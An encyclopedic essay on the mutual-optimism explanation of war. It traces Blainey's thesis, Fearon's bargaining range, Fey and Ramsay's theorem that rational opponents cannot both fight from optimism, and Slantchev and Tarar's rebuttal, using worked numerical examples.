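# Mutual optimism as a cause of war and transparency as its remedy

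## The claim that wars begin when both sides expect too much

In the study of international conflict, mutual optimism means that two rivals each expect so much from fighting that no peaceful division of what they dispute could satisfy both. It is one of the best-known explanations of why wars start. If wrong estimates of relative power do cause wars, better information about power should prevent some of them. The modern form of the argument comes from the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey, who published *The Causes of War* in 1973. Political scientists often cite the 1988 edition, and a fourth edition, with new material on Ukraine and Gaza, came out in 2025.

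### Blainey's survey of wars since 1700

Blainey began the research in the late 1960s, when he was professor of economic history at the University of Melbourne. A student leader pressed him to lecture on the causes of war while the campus was quarrelling over Vietnam. He agreed on condition that the class could discuss every war except that one, as he recalls in a passage reprinted in Rationale's *Blainey’s ‘quiet classic’ on war and peace*. The book that followed covers international wars fought since 1700, in Europe and elsewhere. He tested the popular theories of war one at a time against examples and counter-examples from small and large wars. He had originally believed some of the theories that did badly.

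He argued instead that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1973) quoted his description of war as "a dispute about measurements". In his account, when two governments quarrel over something that matters to both, each decides how much to concede by considering what would happen if they fought. If both think the same side is stronger, the weaker one grudgingly gives way and they avoid war. If each thinks itself the stronger, each holds out for terms that the other finds absurd. Diplomacy gives them no measure of power that both will accept, so they get one by fighting. Peace therefore depends on rough agreement about strength, and a war ends once the fighting has restored that agreement.

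"Strength" here means a good deal more than armies. Blainey lists seven things that go into a government's estimate:

- military strength, and the ability to apply it in the place where the war would happen;
- how outside nations would behave;
- unity or discord at home and in the enemy's country;
- memories of the last war, or forgetfulness about it;
- whether the economy could sustain the war;
- nationalism and ideology;
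- the personality and mental qualities of the leaders.

*Why Do We Have Wars* (Jane Takes On History, 2022), a blog summary of the 1988 edition, points out that most of these are matters of judgement, and the judgements can be wrong.

Several of Blainey's findings contradicted common views. He found that a clear preponderance of power on one side kept the peace better than a balance of power, which diplomats had long praised as the guarantee of peace. Peace lasted longer after decisive victories and harsh treaties than after milder settlements, though probably for no more than a generation. According to the Hoover Institution's account of his book, wars came most often when states were confident about their future, including their economic future. Blainey also rejected the idea that rulers start foreign wars to distract from trouble at home, partly because disunity at home makes leaders less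 optimistic and so less inclined to fight, as Lehmann explains in *The Paradoxes of War*.

A survey of this kind can show that optimism was common on the eve of wars. It is much weaker at showing how often two equally optimistic governments got through a crisis without fighting, which we would need to know before saying that optimism raises the risk of war. Blainey gives his two opening chapters to peace and complains that historians neglect it. He observes that they attribute the calm after 1815 to war-weariness and leave the second long calm, after 1871, unexplained. But crises that ended without war are harder to list than wars, and his evidence is thinnest on them.

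### Why costly wars are a puzzle

Blainey largely assumed that two states which both expect to win will fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why they would. War destroys lives and property on both sides, so both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war finally produces.

The Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation at the University of California (IGCC, 2025) asks why, if one side will clearly win, the other does not give in at the outset. It also asks why two sides that will fight to a standoff do not settle before people are killed.

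Fearon set aside two familiar explanations for war. One is that leaders may be irrational, and the other is that they may escape the costs of the wars they order because soldiers and citizens bear them. He thought the second was very important in practice, but he wanted to know whether war could happen between governments with neither problem, each acting as a single rational decision-maker.

Suppose the stake is worth 1 to each side and the winner of a war takes all of it. State A wins with probability *p*, and fighting inflicts losses worth *c* on A and *d* on B. A side's war payoff is its believed probability of winning, times the value of the stake, minus its losses from fighting. For A that is *p* − *c*, and for B it is 1 − *p* − *d*. The two payoffs add up to 1 − (*c* + *d*), which is less than 1, so a peaceful settlement always leaves a surplus of *c* + *d* for the two sides to split.

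The settlements that both sides prefer to war form the bargaining range. A's share in these settlements lies between *p* − *c* and *p* + *d*, so the range is as wide as the two sides' costs combined. In Fearon's example, two players divide $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full amount. War is worth $30 to each player, so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 is better for both.

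The range exists whatever the value of *p*, although a stronger A gets a better deal. The IGCC essay concludes from this that power affects who gains from a settlement but not the probability of war. This seems to conflict with Blainey's finding about preponderance. The two are consistent if a lopsided balance keeps the peace only because it is easy to judge. In that case, an even balance that both sides could measure accurately would keep the peace just as well.

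The result needs three assumptions, none of which Fearon thinks is very strong: there is some true probability of victory, leaders do not love risk for its own sake, and either the stake can be divided or one side can compensate the other with money or concessions on another issue.

Fearon accepts two explanations as coherent and plausible for why states fail to settle within the bargaining range. One is that a side knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to misrepresent it. Strength here means capabilities, which include anything that affects the probability of winning, such as forces, plans, allies and technology. Resolve is willingness to bear the costs of fighting for the stake. Capabilities affect *p*, while resolve affects *c* and *d*, because those costs are measured relative to what each side stands to gain. A government that cares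 a great deal about the stake has a low *c* even if it expects heavy casualties.

Fearon's other answer is a commitment problem, in which a settlement exists but one side cannot be trusted to keep it, typically because power is shifting. Suppose that A would win a war today with probability 0.4 and next year with probability 0.8, and both sides know it. If war costs each side 0.1, fighting today is worth 0.5 to B. A can promise B half the stake for ever, but next year war will be worth only 0.1 to B, and A will be able to demand nearly everything. No court can enforce A's promise, so B may do better to fight now. Both governments agree on the odds and costs, so mutual optimism would not be the cause of this war, and more information about A's forces would not prevent it.

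### The condition for mutual optimism

Now suppose the two sides disagree about the odds. A puts its own chance of winning at *p*, and B puts its own chance at *r*. If they agreed, *p* and *r* would add up to 1.

A will accept a share *x* only if *x* is at least *p* − *c*. B gets the rest, 1 − *x*, and will accept it only if it is at least *r* − *d*. Add the two requirements together and *x* drops out: a settlement exists only if *p* + *r* − *c* − *d* is no more than 1. Turned round, there is no settlement when

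*p* + *r* − 1 > *c* + *d*.

Two sides are mutually optimistic when their believed chances of victory add up to more than 1 and the excess is greater than their combined costs of fighting.

Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6, so that the two beliefs sum to 0.3 more than 1. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, A expects a payoff of 0.6 from war and B expects 0.5. Together they would need 1.1 from a stake worth 1, so no deal exists. If each side loses 0.2 instead, the expected payoffs fall to 0.5 and 0.4, and both sides would accept any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6. The beliefs are equally inflated in both cases, but the larger losses from fighting make a deal possible in the second.

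| A's believed chance | B's believed chance | Cost to each | A's war payoff | B's war payoff | Sum | Settlement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |

In the third row, B thinks it will probably lose, whereas in the usual picture of mutual optimism both governments expect to win. But A is so confident that it will leave B no more than 0.2, and B thinks a fight is worth 0.3. One of the two must put its chances above a half, since the beliefs must add up to more than 1. The other only has to rate its own chances higher than its opponent rates them.

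In the fourth row A is just as confident, and B agrees that it would very likely lose. If the available settlement is an even split, A prefers war to it and B does not. This is unilateral optimism. A larger offer, say 0.85 of the stake to A, would satisfy both, so whether they fight depends on whether B works out how much A wants and is willing to give it.

"Disagreement about relative strength" is too loose a description of the cause. The two sides in the last row also disagree, but each overrates the other, which makes a deal easier to find. Blainey's fuller statement is more accurate. He wrote that war is highly likely if both sides expect to win easily, and unlikely if neither is confident or if both expect victory only after long fighting. Long fighting is a high cost, so he accounted for both sides of the inequality, though he never wrote it as one.

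The arithmetic also weakens one of his supporting arguments. He says that at least one nation must have miscalculated on the eve of every war, because at least one went on to lose. But losing does not show that the estimate was wrong, since a government that gave itself a 40 percent chance of winning and lost may have had the odds right. Showing that two governments were mutually optimistic requires evidence of what they believed before the war, which its result does not provide.

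Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), break the same condition into parts. A might have an untested weapon that gives it a 0.8 probability of winning if it works and 0.3 if it fails. A thinks the weapon has an 80 percent chance of working, while B thinks it has a 20 percent chance. A then puts its own odds at 0.7, while B puts A's odds at 0.4 and hence its own at 0.6. These are the same beliefs as in the first row. The excess of 0.3 is the gap in beliefs about the weapon (0.6) times the difference the weapon makes (0.5).

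So even a modest disagreement about the weapon can be dangerous if the weapon would greatly change the odds of winning. If it would change them by less than 0.2, even complete disagreement about it could not close the bargaining range at costs of 0.1 each. Slantchev's example of something that makes war more likely is an untested technology that might prove decisive.

### How fighting changes the estimates

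If incompatible expectations start a war, they have to change before it can stop. *How a War Ends* (Wittman 1979) complements Blainey's claim by treating the end of a war as a calculation by both sides, who fight on unless both believe that a settlement would make them better off. In the terms used above, the two war payoffs, calculated from the current state of the battlefield onward, have to fall until they sum to less than 1. Converging estimates will lower them. If B, in the first row of the table, loses enough battles to lower its estimate of its chances from 0.6 to 0.45, its payoff falls to 0.35 and the sum falls to 0.95. A settlement is then possible even though A is as confident as ever.

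Rising costs also make a settlement more likely. Wittman therefore concludes that a reduction in hostilities can make a settlement less likely and prolong the war, because it lowers the costs of continuing to fight.

Slantchev describes the learning as slow and noisy. The stronger side does better on average, but chance decides particular battles, and a government that wants to stay hopeful can usually point to a recent success. In a separate article, Slantchev argued that the usual emphasis on who will win militarily is misleading. Most wars stop while both sides could still fight, and on his account they end because opponents come to agree about what each is willing to concede.

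This explanation does not cover one class of wars. Reiter (2010) points out that a belligerent whose hopes have faded may keep fighting because it does not trust its adversary to abide by the peace, so the commitment problem can also keep a war from ending.

### Hidden facts and wishful thinking

The inequality takes the beliefs as given, but their source matters to anyone who hopes to change them. Fearon distinguishes three possible sources of disagreement. Leaders may have private information. Emotion may bias them, for instance if they come to believe their own nationalist rhetoric about their soldiers' courage. Or the question may be so hard that competent analysts with the same facts reach different answers about how a new tactic or technology will perform. Under economists' strict definition of rationality, only private information is a rational source of disagreement, because two fully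 rational people with identical information should arrive at the same odds.

Fearon noticed that most of Blainey's explanations are not rationalist, though political scientists tend to read him as a rationalist. Blainey writes of "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", and he blames patriotic fervour, crowd psychology and leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with yes-men. Later psychology gave this side of the argument more support. In *Why Hawks Win*, the subject of American Heritage's *Optimism in War*, Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argue that ordinary psychological impulses incline leaders to be too optimistic when fighting starts and too slow to make concessions.

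In the example of the untested weapon, suppose that A is confident because it has run secret trials and they went well. If B could see the results, it might raise its estimate that the weapon works from 20 percent to 60 percent. B's believed chance of winning would then drop from 0.6 to 0.4. With costs of 0.1 each, the two sides' expected payoffs from war would sum to 0.9, so there would be a settlement that both preferred to fighting. Disclosure would solve the problem here, but it is hard to achieve. A would claim success whether or not the trials had succeeded, so B has no reason to believe A without evidence, and a demonstration good enough to convince B might also teach B how to defeat the weapon. This is why Fearon says that lack of information cannot be the whole cause of a war, and that one must also explain what stops the two sides from sharing it.

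Suppose instead that there were no trials, and A is confident because its generals are proud of the weapon and nobody at court will contradict them. A then has no evidence to disclose. If B opened its own arsenal to A's inspectors, A might well interpret the inventory just as optimistically. Any remedy would have to come from inside A's government, through a change in who gets to give the leader bad news. Honest disagreement over a hard question is an intermediate case, because pooling the data will help only if the two sides also come to agree on how to interpret it.

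The sources of optimism are difficult to tell apart from the outside. A minister who assured his colleagues of a quick victory may have known about a plan that the enemy had not discovered, or he may have believed his own country's newspapers. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera attached a call for transparency to his chapter on false optimism, but that remedy is better suited to the minister with the secret plan. The sharpest objection to the theory also concerns secrets, where both governments reason well but know different things. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) set out to answer critics who argue that two such governments would correct their beliefs before the fighting started.

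## The proof that rational opponents cannot both choose war out of optimism

Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay criticize the mutual optimism explanation of war in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). They accept that two governments with different secrets can form estimates of victory that add up to more than 1. But they argue that a government learns something about its rival when it finds the rival willing to fight, and if it reasons properly, it will lower its own estimate before the war starts. They use a dice example and then a general theorem to argue that this correction is always large enough to prevent the war, provided that either side can still settle.

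### The dice game

Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and see only their own number. They then announce at the same moment whether they want to play. If both say yes, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, nothing changes hands in a tie, and each player also pays a cost of less than 1/6. If either says no, both get 0.

If the players think only about their own dice, Alice assumes that Bob's die is equally likely to show any number. With a 4, she would beat three of his numbers and lose to two, so she expects to win 1/6, which is more than the cost of playing. She expects to win more with a 5 or a 6 and to lose money with a 3. She therefore plays with a 4 or more, and so does Bob. They both play in a quarter of all rolls, and each time both expect a profit, even though one player's win is the other's loss and both pay the cost.

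Alice can infer something about Bob's die from his agreement to play. Even if he doesn't reason this way himself, he refuses with a 3 or less, so he must have at least a 4 whenever the game goes ahead. If Alice has a 4, she can tie at best, so she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Bob should also refuse with a 4.

That leaves both playing only with a 5 or a 6. If Alice has a 5, she ties if Bob also has a 5 and loses if he has a 6. So she stops playing with a 5, and Bob does the same. But if both play only with a 6, every game is a tie, and they pay the cost of playing and gain nothing. So neither plays, even with a 6.

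The table shows Alice's average winnings, before the cost, in the games that Bob agrees to play.

| Alice's roll | Bob plays with any number | Bob plays with 4, 5 or 6 | Bob plays with 5 or 6 | Bob plays only with 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1/6 | −2/3 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | +1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 6 | +5/6 | +2/3 | +1/2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows that Alice's choice with a 6 depends on how far she thinks Bob has followed the argument. If he has stopped at any earlier round, she should play, because she would win at least 1/2 on average. She refuses only because she expects him to have followed it to the end. Fey and Ramsay build in this expectation by looking for a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, a pair of rules, one for each player, where each rule is the best reply to the other given what that player has seen.

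### Why a rival's willingness to fight is bad news

The same inference applies to armies. Suppose that each of two governments is equally likely to have a strong army or a weak one, and only the government itself knows which. Two equally strong armies each have a 0.5 probability of winning, and a strong army beats a weak one with probability 0.9. A government with a strong army puts its chance of winning at 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9.

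If both armies are strong, the two estimates add up to 1.4, even though neither government has made a mistake. With costs of 0.1 each, both governments expect 0.6 from war. No division of the stake could give both of them that much, so they are mutually optimistic.

A government with a weak army puts its chance of winning at only 0.3, so it would prefer an even split to war. A rival that rejects an even split must therefore have a strong army. Once A sees B reject it, A lowers its own estimate from 0.7 to 0.5, and its expected payoff from war falls to 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would get by settling. B makes the same correction. Each government's optimism was reasonable given what it knew at first, but it has to give up that optimism once it learns that the other side also wants to fight.

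### The theorem and its assumptions

To make the argument general, Fey and Ramsay imagine a list of every situation the two countries might be in. Each entry, or "state of the world", is a full description of forces, plans, allies and anything else that matters. In every state the two sides' true chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the shares they would get from a settlement. Neither side need know which state it is in, but each can rule some out. The theorem then rests on these assumptions:

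- The two sides have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Any disagreement between them comes from private information.
- War costs both sides something, and both know it.
- War happens only if both sides stand firm.
- Either side can always choose a settlement instead, even when the other stands firm. The terms may depend on the state of the world, and each side may have private information about them, but they do not depend on which side asked to talk.
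- War is self-evident on the eve of fighting. In every state in which war is about to happen, each side knows that it is about to happen. This makes the coming war common knowledge: both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end.
- Each side draws every conclusion that its information allows.

Under these conditions, Fey and Ramsay prove, no Bayesian-Nash equilibrium exists in which war ever occurs.

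Suppose there were an equilibrium in which both sides chose war out of optimism. In every state where it leads to war, A must expect at least as much from war as from settling, so A's believed chance of winning must be at least its expected share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting. Since the war is self-evident, A can rule out every state in which peace would hold, and its estimates are averages over war states alone. When those estimates are averaged over all the war states, A's chance of winning must still be at least its share plus its cost. The same is true of B. The two sides' chances sum to 1, and so do their shares, so adding the two inequalities would make 1 at least as large as 1 plus the costs of war, which is impossible.

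With an even split on offer and costs of 0.1 each, both sides would fight only if each put its chance of winning at 0.6 or more. If their beliefs were right on average, each side would win at least 60 percent of these wars, which is impossible because they can't both win the same war.

Fey and Ramsay's result assumes very little about the crisis. The settlement can be lopsided, the negotiations can follow any procedure, and the two governments can decide simultaneously or one after the other. Wittman's version of the argument, in which the settlement on offer is a fixed division, is a special case, so the war he described could not begin in this setting, whatever the division.

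Fey and Ramsay define mutual optimism a little differently from the inequality given earlier, leaving out the costs of war. Under their definition, both sides rate their chance of winning above the share they expect from a settlement. The theorem does not depend on this choice, because Fey and Ramsay subtract the costs when they work out who would fight.

### Agreeing to disagree and refusing to trade

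Economists had already reached similar conclusions about disagreement. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proved that two people with a common prior cannot assign different probabilities to an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the concepts are in place.

His illustration uses a coin with an unknown bias and two people who at first regard every degree of bias as equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and the first gets heads while the second gets tails. The first now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the second at 1/3. If they tell each other these figures and trust each other, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, because a figure of 2/3 could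 come from a single toss or from four. But if they keep exchanging revised figures, they will end up with the same one.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's example, one person's probability is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's number, but the second is unsure whether the first knows his. Aumann's theorem rules out disagreement only when the estimates are common knowledge. That condition is hard to meet in a crisis, because governments rarely tell each other their honest odds and have little reason to believe what they hear. Fearon and others had connected the theorem to war, but Fey and Ramsay criticize them for concentrating on whether the estimates are common knowledge. *Mutual Optimism and War* requires only that the coming war be common knowledge, so the two governments never need to announce an estimate.

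The proof more closely resembles the no-trade theorem in Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), which concerns traders who have already made every exchange worth making and then each receive private news. Their only remaining motive to trade is the hope of a favourable bet, and a bet that favours one trader works against another. Each trader should therefore ask why anyone is willing to take the other side. If the traders agree on what any given news would mean and dislike risk, they make no trades, however the market works. Milton Harris named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

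War resembles such a bet, except that both sides suffer losses from fighting, whoever wins. In the trading models, a trader compares a risky asset with something of fixed value. Fey and Ramsay extend these models by allowing governments to be uncertain about the settlement as well as the war, and to have private information about both.

Milgrom and Stokey give an example that shows how much reasoning the result requires. Two people receive different clues about a bet, and each concludes from his own clue that he has a 2/3 chance of winning. If they reason no further, they bet. They still bet if each also asks what the other's acceptance reveals. In every case that he cannot rule out, the other's clue would also favour betting, so the acceptance seems uninformative. Each must work through which clues would make the other refuse, and how the other would react to his own possible refusals, before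 he discovers that the bet can go ahead only when the true odds are even. A slight dislike of risk is then enough to stop them.

So people who think one step ahead can reach the same outcome as people who do not think ahead at all. Likewise, a cabinet that asks "why are they so confident?" has begun the right argument, but it may stop before the argument changes its decision.

### Which mistakes bring optimistic wars back

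Because real leaders do not reason perfectly, Fey and Ramsay tested how much error the theorem allows. Their second theorem does not require each side to draw every conclusion available to it, only that two weaker conditions hold. A government must never rule out the true state of the world. Its information must also be "nested", meaning that if two sets of possibilities it might be left with overlap, one lies wholly inside the other.

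These conditions allow for some common mistakes in reasoning. For example, a government's spies may report at once if the enemy mobilises and send nothing if it does not. A careful government would infer from their silence that the enemy has not mobilised, but an inattentive one would still think either was possible. War from mutual optimism remains impossible even if both governments make this mistake.

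War out of mutual optimism also remains impossible if leaders refuse to hear bad news. Suppose that a new weapon is equally likely to work or fail, and that it gives A a 0.8 chance of winning if it works and 0.2 if it fails. A's leader believes reports of success and dismisses reports of failure, so after a failed trial he still puts his chance at 0.5 instead of 0.2. He is much too hopeful, but 0.5 is the correct average over the two cases he fails to tell apart, and given the cost of war, it is too low for him to refuse an even split. If he fights only when the weapon works, B can infer from his refusal to settle that it works, and B will settle.

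Other errors do make war possible again. The most obvious is ruling out the true state of affairs. A leader who is certain to lose can wrongly rule out that his position is hopeless and think he will probably win. If his opponent correctly expects to win, neither will want to settle.

Overlapping information is a subtler problem. Fey and Ramsay's example uses numbered states, but it is easier to follow as a story about a weapon. Country 1 wins for certain if its weapon is sound and loses for certain if the weapon has either a bad fuse or a badly trained crew. The probability is 3/7 that the weapon is sound and 2/7 for each fault. If the weapon is sound, the country's staff know it. If the fuse is bad, they can rule out a problem with the crew, but they think the weapon may be sound. If the crew is badly trained, they can rule out a bad fuse, but they still think the weapon may be sound.

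With either fault, country 1 puts its chance of winning at 3/5. Country 2 cannot tell the three cases apart and correctly puts its own chance at 4/7, so the two estimates add up to about 1.17. With an even split on offer and costs of 0.05 each, both countries prefer to fight in all three cases, although country 1 will win only three wars in seven. (The paper prints a narrower range of settlements than these numbers imply, but war is possible on either calculation.) The staff err because they never ask why, if the weapon were sound, they had not been able to confirm it. They count the favourable case whichever fault is present, so their estimates are too high on average, unlike the leader's in the earlier example. Country 2 has made no mistake, so faulty reasoning on one side is enough to make war possible.

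*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (Serena 2019) derives mutual optimism from a further failing, "informational naivety", which means not inferring a rival's strength from its actions. Bidders in auctions make a similar mistake, known as the winner's curse. Each has a private estimate of the object's value, and they tend to bid too much because they forget that they will win mainly when everyone else's estimate was lower. Experienced adults make this mistake with money, which does not prove that governments make it over war, but does suggest that the full chain of inference in the dice game is demanding.

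Fey and Ramsay's second theorem does not cover this kind of naivety, because it still requires the war to be self-evident. A naive Alice with a 4 keeps counting the games she would win against Bob's 1, 2 or 3, although Bob would never agree to play them. To satisfy the condition, she has to rule out every possibility in which Bob would have said no, not just notice that he has said yes. The proof relies heavily on this condition, which is more demanding than "self-evident" sounds as a description of two armies facing each other across a border.

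### When the two sides start from different beliefs

The proof also depends heavily on the assumption of a common prior. Without it, two governments can disagree even if neither has a secret. Suppose A and B have seen all the same trial results but judge a new kind of weapon differently, so A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6. A already knows how confident B is and thinks B has misread the evidence. A therefore learns nothing new from B's willingness to fight and has no reason to lower its estimate. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam published a model in 2004 in which differing priors lead to war, and Fey and Ramsay agree that this can happen.

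The paper adds an equivalence between the two departures from the standard model. For any game in which the players share a prior but process information imperfectly, it constructs another in which the players reason perfectly from different priors and have the same best choices. The construction also works in reverse. Some differences in priors therefore correspond to harmless errors, such as inattention, and leave the theorem intact, while others correspond to the errors that permit war. The abstract's claim that the result "extends" to differing priors is true only of the harmless kind.

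Fey and Ramsay prefer to speak of flawed information because differing priors don't explain why the two sides disagree. Their preference reflects a long-running dispute among economists. Aumann credits John Harsanyi with the strict view of rationality mentioned earlier, that people with the same information should assign the same odds. Yet Aumann concedes that people who respect each other's opinions strongly disagree all the time, and that his own theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi. He suggests that one reason for such disagreement is that each person suspects the other of systematic bias. A government that attributes its enemy's confidence to propaganda will not treat that confidence as evidence of strength.

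The theorem is thus most damaging to the version of Blainey's argument in which both governments are rational and hold different secrets. Fey and Ramsay's own analysis allows for war when the moods and flattery that Blainey stressed lead a government to rule out defeat.

### A test of logic

Fey and Ramsay chose their assumptions to isolate mutual optimism as a cause of war, and do not present them as a description of how crises work. If war can occur in a model even when one side would rather settle, a war in that model might have another cause. Under their assumptions, a side that is not optimistic prefers the settlement and can always have it, so any war would have to come from mutual optimism. The theorem shows that no war occurs under these assumptions.

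One of Fey and Ramsay's examples shows why the terms of the settlement must not depend on who asks for it. Two countries each have an even chance of winning, and both know it. If both negotiate, they split the stake. If only one negotiates, the other takes everything. If both stand firm, they fight. Each does better by standing firm whatever the other does, since half the stake less the cost of war is better than nothing. So they fight, although neither has any secret and both agree on the odds. Fey and Ramsay say that such wars may well happen, but that optimism does not explain them.

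Fey and Ramsay illustrate the result informally with a telephone hot line between two governments. If both know that they are about to fight, at least one will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept. Fey and Ramsay do not deny that incomplete information is an important part of the puzzle of war. A government may, for example, make a firm demand without knowing how strong its rival is, and find itself committed to a war it would now prefer to avoid. They regard this as a war caused by private information, but by the time it starts only one side wants it.

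The right to settle prevents war only if each side also makes the inference about its opponent, so the theorem is not true by construction. Naive players in the dice game can also refuse to play, yet they play a quarter of the time. Most earlier accounts of mutual optimism left out this inference. If the theorem's assumptions held, the usual case for transparency would fail too. Opening both sides' arsenals to inspection might change the terms of a settlement, but it could not prevent any wars, because none would occur.

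Despite these qualifications, Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism is not a coherent rationalist explanation of war and that scholars "should look elsewhere" for causes. They suggest reconsidering 1914 by asking whether Germany's leaders expected to do well or, as Moltke wrote, wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. But their theorem covers settings where both sides must consent to war, and a state can usually start a war alone. The theorem supports their advice only if real crises are sufficiently like those settings. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), Fey and Ramsay allowed either side to start a war alone and found that war could break out even between two pessimists. Slantchev and Tarar accept the 2007 theorem as mathematics, but they consider two of its assumptions so implausible that we can learn little from it about real crises.

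## Models in which optimism on both sides does lead to war

The 2007 theorem assumes that each government can get a settlement whenever it wants one, on terms that do not depend on who asked to talk. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that this lets a country impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In the models they prefer, a country that wants peace must offer terms its opponent will accept, and war can follow when both sides are optimistic.

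### Peace on any terms

In their simplest example, neither country has private information. Each has an equal chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives A 0.8 of the stake and B 0.2. B would rather fight than take 0.2, but under the theorem's rules war happens only if both stand firm. A prefers the settlement, so it asks to negotiate, and B has to accept.

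A could satisfy B by offering 0.3, but it has no reason to offer that much when B cannot fight without A's consent. The peace in this example therefore does not depend on what either side believes. In the *Online Appendix for “Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War”* (2010), Slantchev and Tarar add that if war required both sides' consent, Saddam Hussein could have stopped the invasion of Iraq by refusing to fight.

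They make a similar complaint about the comparison with traders. A trader can decline a bet and keep what he has, but a government that declines a war may have to make concessions to its opponent. Traders and governments also have different incentives to reveal or hide what they know. A trader with good news hides it, because otherwise nobody will bet with him, whereas a government with a strong army wants its rival to know, because a worried rival concedes more. But a government with a weak army wants to look strong for the same reason, so a show of willingness to fight may be a bluff.

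The appendix also relaxes the other assumption, that the terms are the same whoever asks for talks. Suppose a settlement gives each side 0.5 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Only B knows whether it is strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. A strong B expects 0.6 from war and will fight, while a weak B will ask for talks. If the terms never change, A should always ask for talks first, whatever it believes about B. Against a weak B it gets 0.5 either way, and against a strong B it avoids a war from which it expects only 0.2.

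Now suppose that A gains an extra 0.03 if it stands firm and B is the one to ask. A will then stand firm whenever it thinks the chance of a strong B is below 1 in 11, and if B turns out to be strong, they fight. Slantchev and Tarar rightly stress that an arbitrarily small advantage is enough to bring war back, so the theorem's claim that war never happens is fragile. But the risk of war shrinks with the advantage. If the gain is 0.003, A will stand firm only if it puts the chance of a strong B below about 1 in 100, so with small advantages the claim would still be nearly true.

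### Offering less and risking war

In Slantchev and Tarar's main model, A makes B a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether B is strong, and they go to war if B rejects it. Political scientists had long used this kind of model to study crises. In an example with the same numbers, B has a 0.7 chance of winning if strong and 0.4 if weak, and fighting costs each side 0.1. B holds 0.2 of the stake and would rather fight than keep only that share, whether it is strong or weak.

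A strong B expects 0.6 from war and a weak B expects 0.3, so A has only two offers to consider. If A offers 0.6, B accepts whether strong or weak, and A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.3, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.7, but a strong B attacks. A then has a 0.3 chance of winning and loses 0.1 by fighting, so it expects 0.2 from the war.

If A gives probability *q* to B being strong, the low offer is worth 0.7 × (1 − *q*) + 0.2 × *q*, or 0.7 − 0.5*q*. This is more than the certain 0.4 whenever *q* is below 0.6. In general, the threshold is the difference between B's two chances of winning, divided by that difference plus the two sides' combined costs. Here that is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6.

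At a belief of 0.5, the low offer is worth 0.45 to A and the generous one 0.4. A therefore makes the low offer, knowing there is an even chance that B is strong and war will follow. Accepting some risk of war for better terms is the risk-return trade-off. If A knew how strong B was, it would offer exactly what B expected from war, and they would not fight. Higher costs of fighting also favour peace. If fighting cost each side 0.2, the threshold would fall to about 0.43, and A would make the generous offer.

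Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when its belief is below the threshold, and B optimistic when it is strong. Under these definitions, war happens if and only if both are optimistic. They also insist that both sides choose this war, since A could have avoided it by making the generous offer and B by accepting the low one.

Their definition of mutual optimism is broader than the earlier inequality, which requires the two sides' war payoffs to add up to more than the whole stake. The table shows the difference.

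| A's belief that B is strong | Value of low offer to A | Value of generous offer to A | Outcome if B is strong | A's war payoff plus strong B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | War | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | War | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Peace | 0.89 |

In the middle row, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.45 and expects only 0.35 from war. Both sides, given their beliefs, would prefer any deal that gives B between 0.60 and 0.65 to war. A does not offer one because it expects more from gambling on an offer of 0.3. The two sides' expected payoffs from war add up to more than the stake only when A's belief is below one third. Between one third and 0.6, a deal exists that both would prefer to war, and they fight because A holds out for a better one. By the stricter definition, mutual optimism always leads to war in this model, but some wars happen without it.

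### What a refusal reveals

Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this model. Once B rejects 0.3, A knows that B is strong, and A would offer 0.6 if the rules allowed a second offer. In their view, A has therefore lost its optimism before the war starts.

Slantchev and Tarar answer that a refusal need not end A's optimism. Suppose B has three equally likely levels of strength, with chances of winning of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and costs are still 0.1 each. A's best opening offer is 0.15, which only the weakest B would accept. If B refuses, A knows that B is one of the other two. If A could then make a final offer, it would propose 0.4 instead of the 0.65 that guarantees peace, because the riskier offer is worth 0.375 to A and the safe one 0.35. So A would still risk war after learning from the first refusal, although a second refusal would show that B was the strongest of the three.

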